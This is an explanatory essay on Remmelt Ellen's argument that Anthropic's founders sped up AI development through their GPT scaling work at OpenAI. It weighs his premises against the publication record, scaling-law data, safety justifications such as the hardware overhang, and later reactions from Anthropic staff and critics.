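# Remmelt Ellen's argument that Anthropic's founders acted as moderate accelerationists

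## The post and the argument it makes

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and started Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of putting safety first. On 1 September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, published a long essay titled *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about catastrophic risk from AI takes place, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time). Ellen argues that the researchers who founded, led or advised Anthropic sped up a technology they themselves call dangerous, and that the safety reasons they gave for doing so were bad.

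### OpenAI, the split and some terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. From 2018 it built a series of language models called GPT, programs that learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The models improved mostly because they grew. GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. Scaling means making a model more capable by training it with more parameters, data and computation. It is a kind of capabilities work, which is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, as opposed to making them safer. People who worry about AI use "timelines" to mean how long AI will take to reach some high level of capability, and "accelerate" to mean shortening that time.

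Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. People pick the better of two outputs, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that the second program rates highly. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others published the method in 2017. They tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed human judgements on less than one per cent of what the software did. They presented it as a way to convey complicated human goals to a machine. RLHF also helped turn raw language models into products that people would pay for, which is why Ellen criticises them for it.

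Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela came to think in 2020 that Altman was putting speed ahead of safety, and that they left with about 15 colleagues. Ellen relies on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, who describes a struggle for control as well as a disagreement about safety. Much of Anthropic's early money came from the safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and forum writers concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two wealthy backers of AI safety work, invested in the first round. Amazon later invested $8 billion.

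### Who is making the argument, and about whom

Ellen helped build the safety community he is writing to. He helped launch the first AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects, and now coordinates the programme with Robert Kralisch. He also co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands. He uses the name Remmelt on LessWrong and the EA Forum. On LessWrong, he gives his job as research coordinator of the camp's Stop/Pause area. In his EA Forum profile, he notes that he has left the effective altruism movement because of its "overreaches".

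The essay continues a complaint Ellen had been making for years. In *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), he listed grants and investments that safety-minded funders had made in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked what would have happened without them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), he argued that even technical safety researchers do harm in expectation by working at these companies, partly because methods for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn them into products. He also complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that listed jobs at the companies. Benjamin Hilton replied on its behalf that it disagreed, and that a job at a lab, even outside safety, could be the best career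 step for some readers.

A stronger belief underlies this argument. A fellow organiser, commenting under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, reported that Ellen thinks aligning AGI is impossible, so no method could ever make it safe. The two disagreed so much about AI risk that they split the camp into separate streams.

In the 2025 essay, Ellen says he focuses on eight collaborators at OpenAI who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, but he never lists them. Dario Amodei, who co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3 and now runs Anthropic, gets most of the attention. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were the first two authors of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked on the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. Jack Clark directed policy at both companies, and Chris Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks. Christiano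 brings the total to eight, though Daniela Amodei also appears often. The term "founders" fits the group only loosely, since Christiano came to Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to appoint a majority of the board.

### The premises

Ellen arranges the essay as a history, in five courses of action. As an argument it comes down to five premises.

1. At OpenAI these researchers scaled GPT and published how they had done it, and this shortened timelines.
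2. Their safety reasons for scaling fail. They held that someone else would have done it anyway, that a lead would give them time to make the models safe, and that using the available hardware early would prevent a more sudden jump later.
3. They then founded a rival company that competed on capabilities, although they had led supporters to expect restraint.
4. Their later conduct added to the harm. They pressed for weak and mostly voluntary rules, built ties with the US military and its contractors, and campaigned on risks that cost Anthropic little to address.
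5. No safety progress at or before Anthropic was large enough to make up for the speed-up.

Ellen concludes that the safety community made a mistake in helping Anthropic start, and asks how the community could better hold such leaders to account.

Ellen admits that he skips many nuances, but he thinks his conclusion holds anyway because of "overdetermination", meaning that an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. He argues that scaling GPT shortened timelines so much that nothing else the group did could compensate, and that founding a competitor would also have been enough by itself to support the conclusion. A reader who rejects everything he writes about OpenAI would therefore still have to answer his claims about Anthropic, and vice versa. He considers the later actions in premise 4 less bad, but still damaging, so they only add to the harm.

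The two routes are less independent than this suggests, because both need premise 5 and the assumption that shorter timelines do more harm than the good that came with them. A critic can reject either of those without disputing the history. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already taken roughly this position in a 2023 reply to Ellen. He guessed that people with effective altruist motives had shortened timelines by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, which he thought was a higher estimate than most people he talked to would give. He still thought their presence there was probably good on net, because of the influence and the safety work it brought.

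The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5, which is the premise Ellen argues for least. He deliberately leaves out the details of technical safety agendas because he has seen no groundbreaking progress in them. In a footnote, he explains this attitude by imagining a conservator who has just broken the handles off some rare Roman vases and asks for support for a "vase safety" project, which will involve breaking more vases to learn how to protect them. Ellen rejects the premise that one must damage vases to save vases, however sophisticated the technical case. The comparison persuades only if the damage is certain and the learning is worth little, and someone who thinks safety research needs powerful models to experiment on will deny that the learning is worth little. For Ellen the question is nearly settled, because he believes nobody can keep AGI safe, so no amount of research could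 have compensated for bringing it closer. Readers who don't share that belief need evidence about what the research achieved, and he gives them only some sceptical passages, mainly on RLHF and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

Ellen writes that he does not offer a balanced analysis because Anthropic's staff already make cogent cases for their work on the forums, while a clear case against it was missing. He omits the good things the founders have done and admits that this feels unfair. His criticism is probably not aimed at those who joined the company later. He concentrates on Amodei because Amodei led throughout and reporters covered him more, and he asks people with inside knowledge to correct him.

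One of Ellen's concessions bears on premise 1. He writes as if Amodei and others in the safety community had built GPT by themselves, but says that this is not true. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling of these models at OpenAI, and Alec Radford, who co-led the work with Amodei, had made no public commitment to safety. Another concession weakens premise 4. Ellen holds that if a company cannot keep its product from harming people now, it has no sound basis for believing that a scaled-up version won't harm future generations. He warns that readers who disagree will get less out of his sections on military ties and on Anthropic's choice of risks.

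### What "moderate accelerationist" means

The word "accelerationist" already had other meanings. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want AI to advance as fast as possible and regard most safety worries as overblown. The investor Nick Davidov told The Independent that "progress can only be cured by more progress", and the engineer Rohan Pandey described building AI as an expression of the universe's "thermodynamic will". The word is also used at the political extremes for people who hope to hasten the collapse of society so that their own utopia can follow. On a scale from accelerationists to "doomers", Vox put OpenAI, Google and Meta nearer the accelerationist end than it put Anthropic.

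A LessWrong commenter complained that the title brought to mind both e/acc and the extremists, neither of which fits most people at Anthropic, and that Ellen had not defined his milder version. By analogy, the commenter asked whether a "moderate communist" would be Hu Jintao, who led China's Communist Party under state capitalism, or the democratic socialist Zohran Mamdani. Readers had to guess whether Ellen meant that Anthropic behaved as if human extinction were only somewhat bad, that it judged that the benefits of speed outweighed the harms, or just that about half of its actions sped up AI against its informal commitments.

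Ellen first defended the title as imperfect but good enough, then edited his introduction. In the new text, he wrote that the researchers acted "in effect" as moderate accelerationists by choosing courses of action that significantly sped up AI development or locked it in, while offering flawed safety reasons. He grants that they had real safety concerns and tried to delay releases. His claim, which someone in the thread summarized as "intent isn't magic", is about what they did rather than what they intended.

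The definition can also be applied to other people. It excludes an e/acc investor, who gives no safety reason for going faster. It includes Altman, who has published the view that short timelines with a slow takeoff (a gradual passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) are the safest combination, and who sped up AI development as head of OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith is harder to classify. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and wrote about what it means for people focused on AI safety to work at such companies. One employee in that role does not speed up AI significantly, so a plain reading excludes him. But the definition also covers locking development in, so anyone who accepts Ellen's 2024 argument that alignment work helps companies sell their models could still count Carlsmith as a moderate accelerationist.

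The label distinguishes Amodei and his colleagues from most worried people who build AI, because they influenced events more, but not from Altman or the founders of DeepMind. Ellen would probably accept that, since he thinks the founders of all three companies recruited and raised money on the strength of their safety concerns, then came to depend on a technology giant. The word "flawed" in the definition is more of a problem. Someone who sped up AI for a sound safety reason would not be a moderate accelerationist, so we have to decide whether the reasons were sound before we can apply the term. The term is therefore shorthand for premises 1 and 2 and adds no evidence for either.

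### How readers responded

The LessWrong version reached 129 points and 72 comments. Only one of Ellen's other posts from the months around it scored higher. One moderator strongly upvoted it but put it on Ellen's personal blog, because the site keeps its front page for timeless writing that isn't "inside baseball", and this post seemed borderline. After Ellen asked for another look, a second moderator found the post fairly factual and thought Amodei was more of a public figure than a community insider, and it went to the front page.

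The essay got 79 points on the EA Forum but almost no discussion. Of the four comments, one was an automatic summary and two were Ellen's. The fourth came from David Mathers, who pointed out that Amodei had asked for narrow rules even in his op-ed against a federal ban on state AI laws. Ellen added this point to the essay.

Ellen also corrected two errors that LessWrong readers pointed out, neither of which affects a premise of his argument. An early investor in Anthropic told him that FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had bought its $500 million of non-voting shares well after the first funding round. Another reader noted that 80,000 Hours restricts its Anthropic listings to jobs at least vaguely related to safety.

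An employee who had worked at Anthropic since 2021 strongly disagreed with the essay as a whole, and said they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years earlier. They called many of its factual claims wrong and found it too one-sided and uncharitable to say much more about. They did not have time for a fuller answer but gave a few specifics. In the employee's experience, neither Hao nor Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner whom Ellen quotes on Anthropic's lobbying, was reliable about the company. The employee also disagreed with Ellen about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy. Ellen replied that he had mostly had to use public information and would welcome the correction of any false claim.

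A person with non-public knowledge looked at this case and strongly disagreed, which is some evidence against it, though that person's career gave them a stake in the answer. A list of errors would have been much stronger evidence. Without one, outsiders can follow up the complaint about sources and the dispute over safety research, which concerns premise 5.

The employee described conditions for quitting, some written down before joining and others when new topics arose later. The later ones included the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement, and a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy tying stronger safeguards to more capable models. A commenter later asked whether the third version of that policy was such a violation. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, answered that it was not,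 because updating a policy is different from violating it.

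## Whether the founders' work at OpenAI sped up AI

Ellen's first premise depends on four pieces of work that OpenAI published between 2017 and 2020: the RLHF paper, GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3. Amodei and his colleagues clearly did much of this work, but it is harder to tell how long the rest of the industry would have taken to do it without them.

### The four publications

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the RLHF paper, has six authors. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown went on to found Anthropic, Jan Leike joined it later, and Christiano became a trustee. They showed that a little human judgement goes a long way. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Ellen stresses this cheapness, and thinks the authors were mainly trying to make software agents useful at a practical price. (Christiano has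 defended the work on safety grounds.)

The speed-up from RLHF was indirect, because the 2017 experiments did not involve language models. The idea was also not OpenAI's alone. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) cites work on learning from preferences from as early as 2012, and three of its six authors, including Leike, then worked at DeepMind. DeepMind researchers set out their own programme for the approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018).

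Alec Radford led the work on the first GPT in 2018. OpenAI trained it for a month on eight graphics chips, with about 5 gigabytes of text, and wrote that there was "significant room for improvement" from using more computation and data. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with more than ten times the parameters and 40 gigabytes of text. Both Amodeis and Jack Clark signed the announcement, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks.

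OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model for about nine months because it feared misuse. Ellen replies that the published description was enough to alert competitors, and that the programmer Connor Leahy used it to train his own version. OpenAI had acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. Within months, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model called GROVER, as OpenAI noted in its six-month review. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, other groups had released larger ones.

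The scaling laws came out in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had enough data, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations a second for a day.) Ten times the computation lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent, but the trend held across eight orders of magnitude.

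This regularity is why publication could draw in rivals. A company deciding whether to pay for a very large model could now train some small ones, fit the curve and estimate what the large one would achieve. Kaplan and colleagues also advised that, with ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use about twice as much data. They expected the trend to break down around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, though they thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 used about a third of that, so a reader of both papers could see that the trend probably had room to continue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links the advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3.

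Ellen objects that the paper drew competitors' attention to faster scaling, which makes little sense for people who want gradual progress. He does not think it contained dangerous secrets. But some of the idea was already public. Kaplan and colleagues say the studies closest to their own were perhaps those by Joel Hestness and others, who found predictable gains from scale in 2017 at the research lab of the Chinese company Baidu. They add that another group published similar predictions just after they finished their own work. Kaplan's group mainly added the formula for computation and the advice to use most of it for larger models.

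Four founders of Anthropic (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) co-wrote the paper. Ellen calls them a majority of the seven founders. The usual list of seven leaves out Benjamin Mann, whom Ellen himself calls a founder. With Mann included, they are four of eight.

OpenAI then acted on the prediction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was ten times larger than any earlier model that used all its parameters on every word. Six of Anthropic's future founders co-wrote the paper, as did Amanda Askell and Tom Henighan, who also moved to Anthropic. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4 per cent, against a previous best of 68 per cent.

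GPT-3's result on the LAMBADA test supports Ellen more than the passages he quotes. Other researchers had noticed that a recent doubling in model size gained only 1.5 points on this test, and had argued that using much more hardware and data was the wrong path. Brown and colleagues answered that the path still looked promising, and GPT-3's score supported them. GPT-3 therefore weakened an argument that might have slowed other companies down. It also impressed researchers at a discussion reported in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), who found it remarkable that its abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

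Ellen dates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, when it appeared at a conference, and writes that the harm had already been done by then. OpenAI had posted the paper in May, before it offered commercial access to the model in June. The earlier date helps his argument, because rivals could read about the method before they could try the product.

### Ellen's growth figures

Ellen calls it reckless to have increased data 100-fold, parameters 1,000-fold and computation 10,000-fold in three years. The published figures for GPT-1 and GPT-3 give somewhat different increases.

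| | GPT-1 (June 2018) | GPT-3 (May 2020) | Growth | Ellen's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 5 GB | 570 GB | about 110-fold | 100-fold |
| Parameters | 117 million | 175 billion | about 1,500-fold | 1,000-fold |
| Computation (petaflop/s-days) | 0.96 | 3,640 | about 3,800-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Time | | | just under 2 years | 3 years |

The 570 gigabytes cover only the filtered web pages, so the true growth in data was a little higher. Computation grew much less than one might expect from the first two rows, because OpenAI made many passes through GPT-1's small dataset in training but less than one full pass through most of GPT-3's.

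Ellen's figure for computation is about 2.6 times the correct one, but he also spreads the growth over an extra year. His numbers imply growth of about 22-fold a year. The real rate, which matters more to his argument than the total, was above 60-fold.

### Karen Hao's account

Ellen relies on Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) for what happened inside OpenAI. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with, and he worked with Radford to build one. After GPT-2, he argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible, without releasing the result immediately, to gain a lead. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful for this kind of training. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale.

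Many colleagues doubted it would work. Some preferred to scale gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted the most ambitious attempt possible. Amodei got his way and soon became a vice-president of research.

Hao also connects GPT-2 to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others in its leadership already favoured investing, but Bill Gates was unmoved by OpenAI's game-playing software and robotic hand. He wanted a model that could digest books and grasp scientific ideas. In April 2019 a small group of researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Ellen infers that without this work OpenAI might have run out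 of computing power before GPT-3. That is possible, but it is unclear that Gates's doubts would have stopped the deal, since Nadella already supported it.

GPT-3 then changed minds at other companies, though mostly below the top leadership. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them in late 2022. DeepMind, however, gave more resources to language models. Geoffrey Irving had joined from OpenAI in 2019 with a memo in favour of scaling, and GPT-3 helped his case. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders were not interested. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without giving up other projects.

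Hao's book draws on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees and executives, as well as company memos and Slack messages, according to Deck's (2025) review, *The True Threat of OpenAI*. OpenAI gave her little access and withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its offices. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of AGI a faith-based idea and rejects the fear that AI will develop agency of its own. She is therefore unlikely to be generous about Amodei's safety reasons, though her views would probably affect how she describes his motives more than her account of who wanted which chips.

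The Anthropic employee who called Hao unreliable was talking about her coverage of Anthropic, and gave no examples. The blogger Andy Masley showed that Hao had misread cubic metres as litres in a figure for the Chilean town of Cerrillos, which made the town's water use 1,000 times too low. At that rate, each resident would have used less than a fifth of a litre a day. Hao replied that she had suspected the units were wrong, asked the water agency, got no answer and relied on local journalists who confirmed the number. She corrected it in late 2025. The error does not affect the passages about OpenAI, but it is somewhat worrying that she published a number she had reason to doubt.

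We can check Hao's account of Amodei's role against a record from the time. In the contributions list at the end of the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues state that Amodei "designed and led the research". They also confirm that Microsoft provided the V100 chips, but say they used part of the cluster, so Amodei may not have got everything he asked for. Hao's reporting is the only source for the objections from Amodei's colleagues and the scene with Gates.

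### Whether others would have done it anyway

Amodei's team expected that if they did not scale GPT, another company soon would. Ellen describes this rationale as "AI progress is inevitable" and thinks it is questionable, mainly because Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT was released. Hao reaches a similar view. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for an expensive technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, nobody else put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT.

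Against this, several companies were already building larger language models. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) traces the "gold rush" to Google's BERT, released in 2018.

| Model | Company | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.3 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
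| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

Ellen writes that Google refrained from training on copyrighted text, and that no other company was prepared to train on text at OpenAI's scale. Google's T5 model contradicts both claims. Google trained it on Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages that includes a great deal of copyrighted writing. Brown and colleagues estimate that T5 processed about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. OpenAI led in model size and training computation, with GPT-3 using nearly ten times as much computation as T5. But Google's training computation was also growing quickly. By the same estimates, it rose from about 6 petaflop/s-days for the large version of BERT to 382 for T5, a roughly 60-fold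 increase in a year, which is close to OpenAI's pace.

A crude extrapolation suggests that without OpenAI, a model the size of GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, about nine months later than it did. In the year after GPT-2, other companies raised the record from 1.5 billion parameters to 17 billion, and another year at that rate would have reached GPT-3's size. Nine months is probably too short. Nvidia modelled its largest system on GPT-2, so part of the trend was a response to OpenAI. Each step also cost about ten times more than the last, and these models gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, which gave a cautious executive a reason to stop. I would not put much weight on the exact number, but the table makes it hard to believe that large language models would have taken many more years without OpenAI.

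Ellen's best evidence can also be used against the argument. If Google, Meta and the Chinese companies barely changed course after GPT-3, then GPT-3 by itself did not start the race. The race started with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nearly two years after Amodei's group had left. Ellen can reply that ChatGPT needed both GPT-3's successors and RLHF, and that the group had laid the foundations of each. That seems right, and it means the group contributed indirectly to the boom, though other people at OpenAI made the decision to release ChatGPT.

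### How much of this was due to Amodei's group

Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Even if he is right, his guess is about the whole company, including Radford, Sutskever and Altman, who did not go to Anthropic. Radford led the work on the first GPT and, according to Brown and colleagues, was the first to show that language models can learn from a few examples in their input. They also describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling. Altman raised the money and wanted to make the largest possible bet.

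The group's own share was still large. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving and used the scaling laws to plan it, Brown and Mann did much of the engineering and ran pre-training experiments, and Amodei led the project. If they had refused, OpenAI would probably have taken the gradual route that some of their colleagues preferred. Compared with that route, their work could plausibly have sped up AI by a year or two, but it is unlikely to have sped it up by as much as Ellen credits to OpenAI as a whole. Greenblatt's guess of six months to three years, for everyone at OpenAI with effective altruist motives, is consistent with this estimate.

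Some of Ellen's critics accept that the founders' work sped up AI. One LessWrong commenter, who thinks it was better for GPT-3 to come early, agreed that its release clearly shortened timelines and had no direct safety benefit. The commenter also thought it fair to say that Anthropic's leaders had advanced timelines significantly.

Ellen wishes the group had reacted to GPT-1 by looking for allies and trying to stop dangerous scaling, even if they lost their jobs. His example is Timnit Gebru, who lost her position at Google after she co-wrote a paper on whether language models had become too big. Google still built larger models after she left, and OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 after Amodei and his colleagues left at the end of 2020. Leaving in 2018 would have hurt OpenAI more, because it had not yet built GPT-2 or found the scaling laws, and refusal then would probably have delayed scaling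 somewhat.

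## Whether safety reasons could justify going faster

The founders could accept that they had shortened timelines and still defend what they did. If someone was going to build these models anyway, a delay might have made things worse, depending on who built them and how suddenly they arrived. The founders, their colleagues and their backers have made several arguments like this.

### A lead to spend on safety

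Amodei wanted OpenAI to build the most capable models first, hold them back for a while and use the time to make them safe. He thought a more reckless competitor would otherwise build them first and release them sooner. For this to work, he needed control over releases, rivals who could not quickly catch up, and something useful to do with the time.

Ellen argues that Amodei had none of these. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of the paper. Ellen says Amodei did not intend this and apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Hao reports that Altman let dissenters believe they had a say in how OpenAI deployed GPT-3 until it was too late to change course. The group had also published its methods, which helped rivals follow. Ellen thinks the group mostly used the time gained to apply RLHF to fairly superficial faults. He adds that any company first to market would have fixed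 many of the same faults, because customers and regulators would have demanded it. Microsoft did so in 2023 after its chatbot Sydney alarmed the public.

Christiano defended RLHF in a post that year. He had seen it as a simple first step towards the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people cannot easily judge. He argued that it mattered little to companies' income at the time, since training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it as it became more valuable. He thought that without it, people would have underestimated their models for longer, then moved faster and more abruptly once they noticed. ChatGPT's success makes his point about income harder to accept, although a different training method might have led to a similar product.

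Ellen's position on RLHF is not quite consistent. He blames it for making GPT something companies could sell, but gives it almost no credit for safety because any company would have done similar work. If so, the commercial harm would also have happened anyway. He can still argue that RLHF did little for safety, but he can't count all of its harm while counting only the safety benefit beyond what other companies would have achieved.

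The plan for a lead failed at OpenAI, mainly because Amodei did not control releases. The group gained that control by founding Anthropic, but they still had to worry about rivals catching up, and they needed research that would make good use of the time a lead would give them.

### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI. Chips improve whether or not anyone trains large models, so developers who start late can move very quickly. Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. If developers wait five years, each dollar buys four times as much. A company that would have started with a $10 million model can spend the same money on one that would have cost $40 million before the wait, and nobody will have had any practice with the smaller model.

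Christiano says this worry was a fairly common motivation at OpenAI in its early days. In hindsight, he thinks the effect was real, and he guesses that it outweighs all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI had been progressing more slowly five years earlier. If he is right, speeding up was good for safety even if the group's own safety research achieved nothing.

But a factor of four is small compared with OpenAI's scaling. At its pace between GPT-1 and GPT-3, training computation grows fourfold in about four months. Five years of cheaper chips would therefore have added only a few months' worth of scaling. The bigger overhang was in money, because large companies could have spent a thousand times more on training but had not yet seen a reason to. If they had all seen one at once in, say, 2025, the jump might have been very sudden.

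That version of the argument is stronger, but it fits Amodei's conduct badly. If he mainly feared a sudden jump, he had good reason to side with the colleagues who wanted to scale gradually, but he overruled them.

Ellen objects that someone racing to the bottom could give the same justification. When existing chips became scarce, Altman tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to invest in making more. The boom after ChatGPT also led Nvidia and its suppliers to spend more on new designs and production, so using up one overhang helped to create more hardware.

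The LessWrong commenter who thinks it was better for GPT-3 to come early accepted Ellen's point about chips but not the conclusion. The commenter still thinks earlier language models mean shorter timelines and a slower takeoff, and cares more about the slower takeoff because it gives people longer to work with early systems and understand them. When Ellen raised the point, he admitted that he did not know how to model it soundly. Neither offered an estimate, and without one it is hard to say whether the boom made the takeoff slower or faster.

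Christiano has since written that a global, enforced pause would reduce risk further if it also covered hardware. Such a pause would stop the overhang from growing. No single laboratory could have imposed one in 2019, so the overhang gave OpenAI a better reason not to stop alone than to go as fast as possible.

### Keeping worried people at the frontier

The same commenter also argues that when people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, companies hire someone else. The main effect is that the remaining researchers care less about the risk, and any slowdown is a smaller effect. For example, if 20 of a company's 100 researchers fear a catastrophe and leave, and the company replaces most of them, its work slows by a few per cent, but almost nobody there still argues for caution.

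Ellen asks what difference the worried people at OpenAI made. He suspects they made things worse in one respect, because their talk of safety led outsiders to trust a dangerous project. If accelerationists at Meta had trained the GPT models instead, he writes, the safety community would at least have known where it stood.

The commenter agrees that Anthropic's leaders advanced timelines but distinguishes them from ordinary employees. The commenter thinks one more employee has very little effect on timelines and possibly a much larger effect on risk. Another reader makes a similar point about spending. Companies invest more than $600 billion a year in AI, a figure the reader took from Ellen, and less than $0.2 billion goes to AI safety, so doubling the smaller sum is far easier than noticeably changing the larger one. This is a good argument for joining a company to do safety research, but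 a weaker one for joining to train bigger models.

The selection argument is also weaker as a defense of the people Ellen is writing about. It works best for people whom a company can easily replace, and Amodei, who pushed through a plan that many of his colleagues doubted, was hard to replace. A leader with that much influence can also make a company more careful, so his defenders need to show what he did with his influence, not just that someone worse might have had the job.

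### Joining Anthropic and leaving it

Carlsmith (2025) makes the case for joining Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the company does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. Frontier companies can do useful things that outsiders can't easily do, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of alarming behaviour and setting an example for the industry. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that this outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but adds that a fair comparison must also account for what its staff would be doing instead.

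Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He agrees that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities, citing Amodei's early GPT work. He thinks the benefits of AI do not justify the risk of building superintelligence now, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He would like an enforced agreement that nobody builds it. Until there is one, he does not think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some of its competitors say they would continue regardless.

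One reader replied that Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. That is unfair, because he answers each objection, but his case depends on Anthropic doing the useful things he lists. He says he is wary of any story in which the company does them at great cost to its business.

Jacob Coxon made the opposite decision in September 2026 and resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, when a model learns from its main body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his resignation statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as careful. He urged other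 researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down.

He mostly objected to where the race would lead. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected that a company under pressure would cut corners. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits what he could have seen of its behavior over time. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from its share price.

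Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right about the danger. The computer scientist Cal Newport quotes the reply in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

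Hubinger's reply did not explain why he stays, but his colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a separate post that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make human extinction less likely. He said the companies continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they fear less responsible rivals. Newport took the replies to mean that these people had no interest in stopping, but Marks had written that many staff at AI companies desperately want to slow down. Marks had also signed a July letter in which, by Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees called for tools to slow automated AI development.

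Coxon and Hubinger agreed on most of the facts, but they were deciding about different jobs. Coxon had worked on capabilities, where Ellen's argument for leaving is strongest, while Hubinger's team studies how models go wrong. Coxon's resignation also drew public attention, which the selection argument leaves out because it treats a resignation only as the loss of one cautious employee. His statement had more than 115 million views within days, far more attention than he could have attracted by staying. Hubinger and Marks then made it more credible by confirming what he said while still working at Anthropic, which nobody could have done if every worried employee had already left.

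### Investing and giving away the returns
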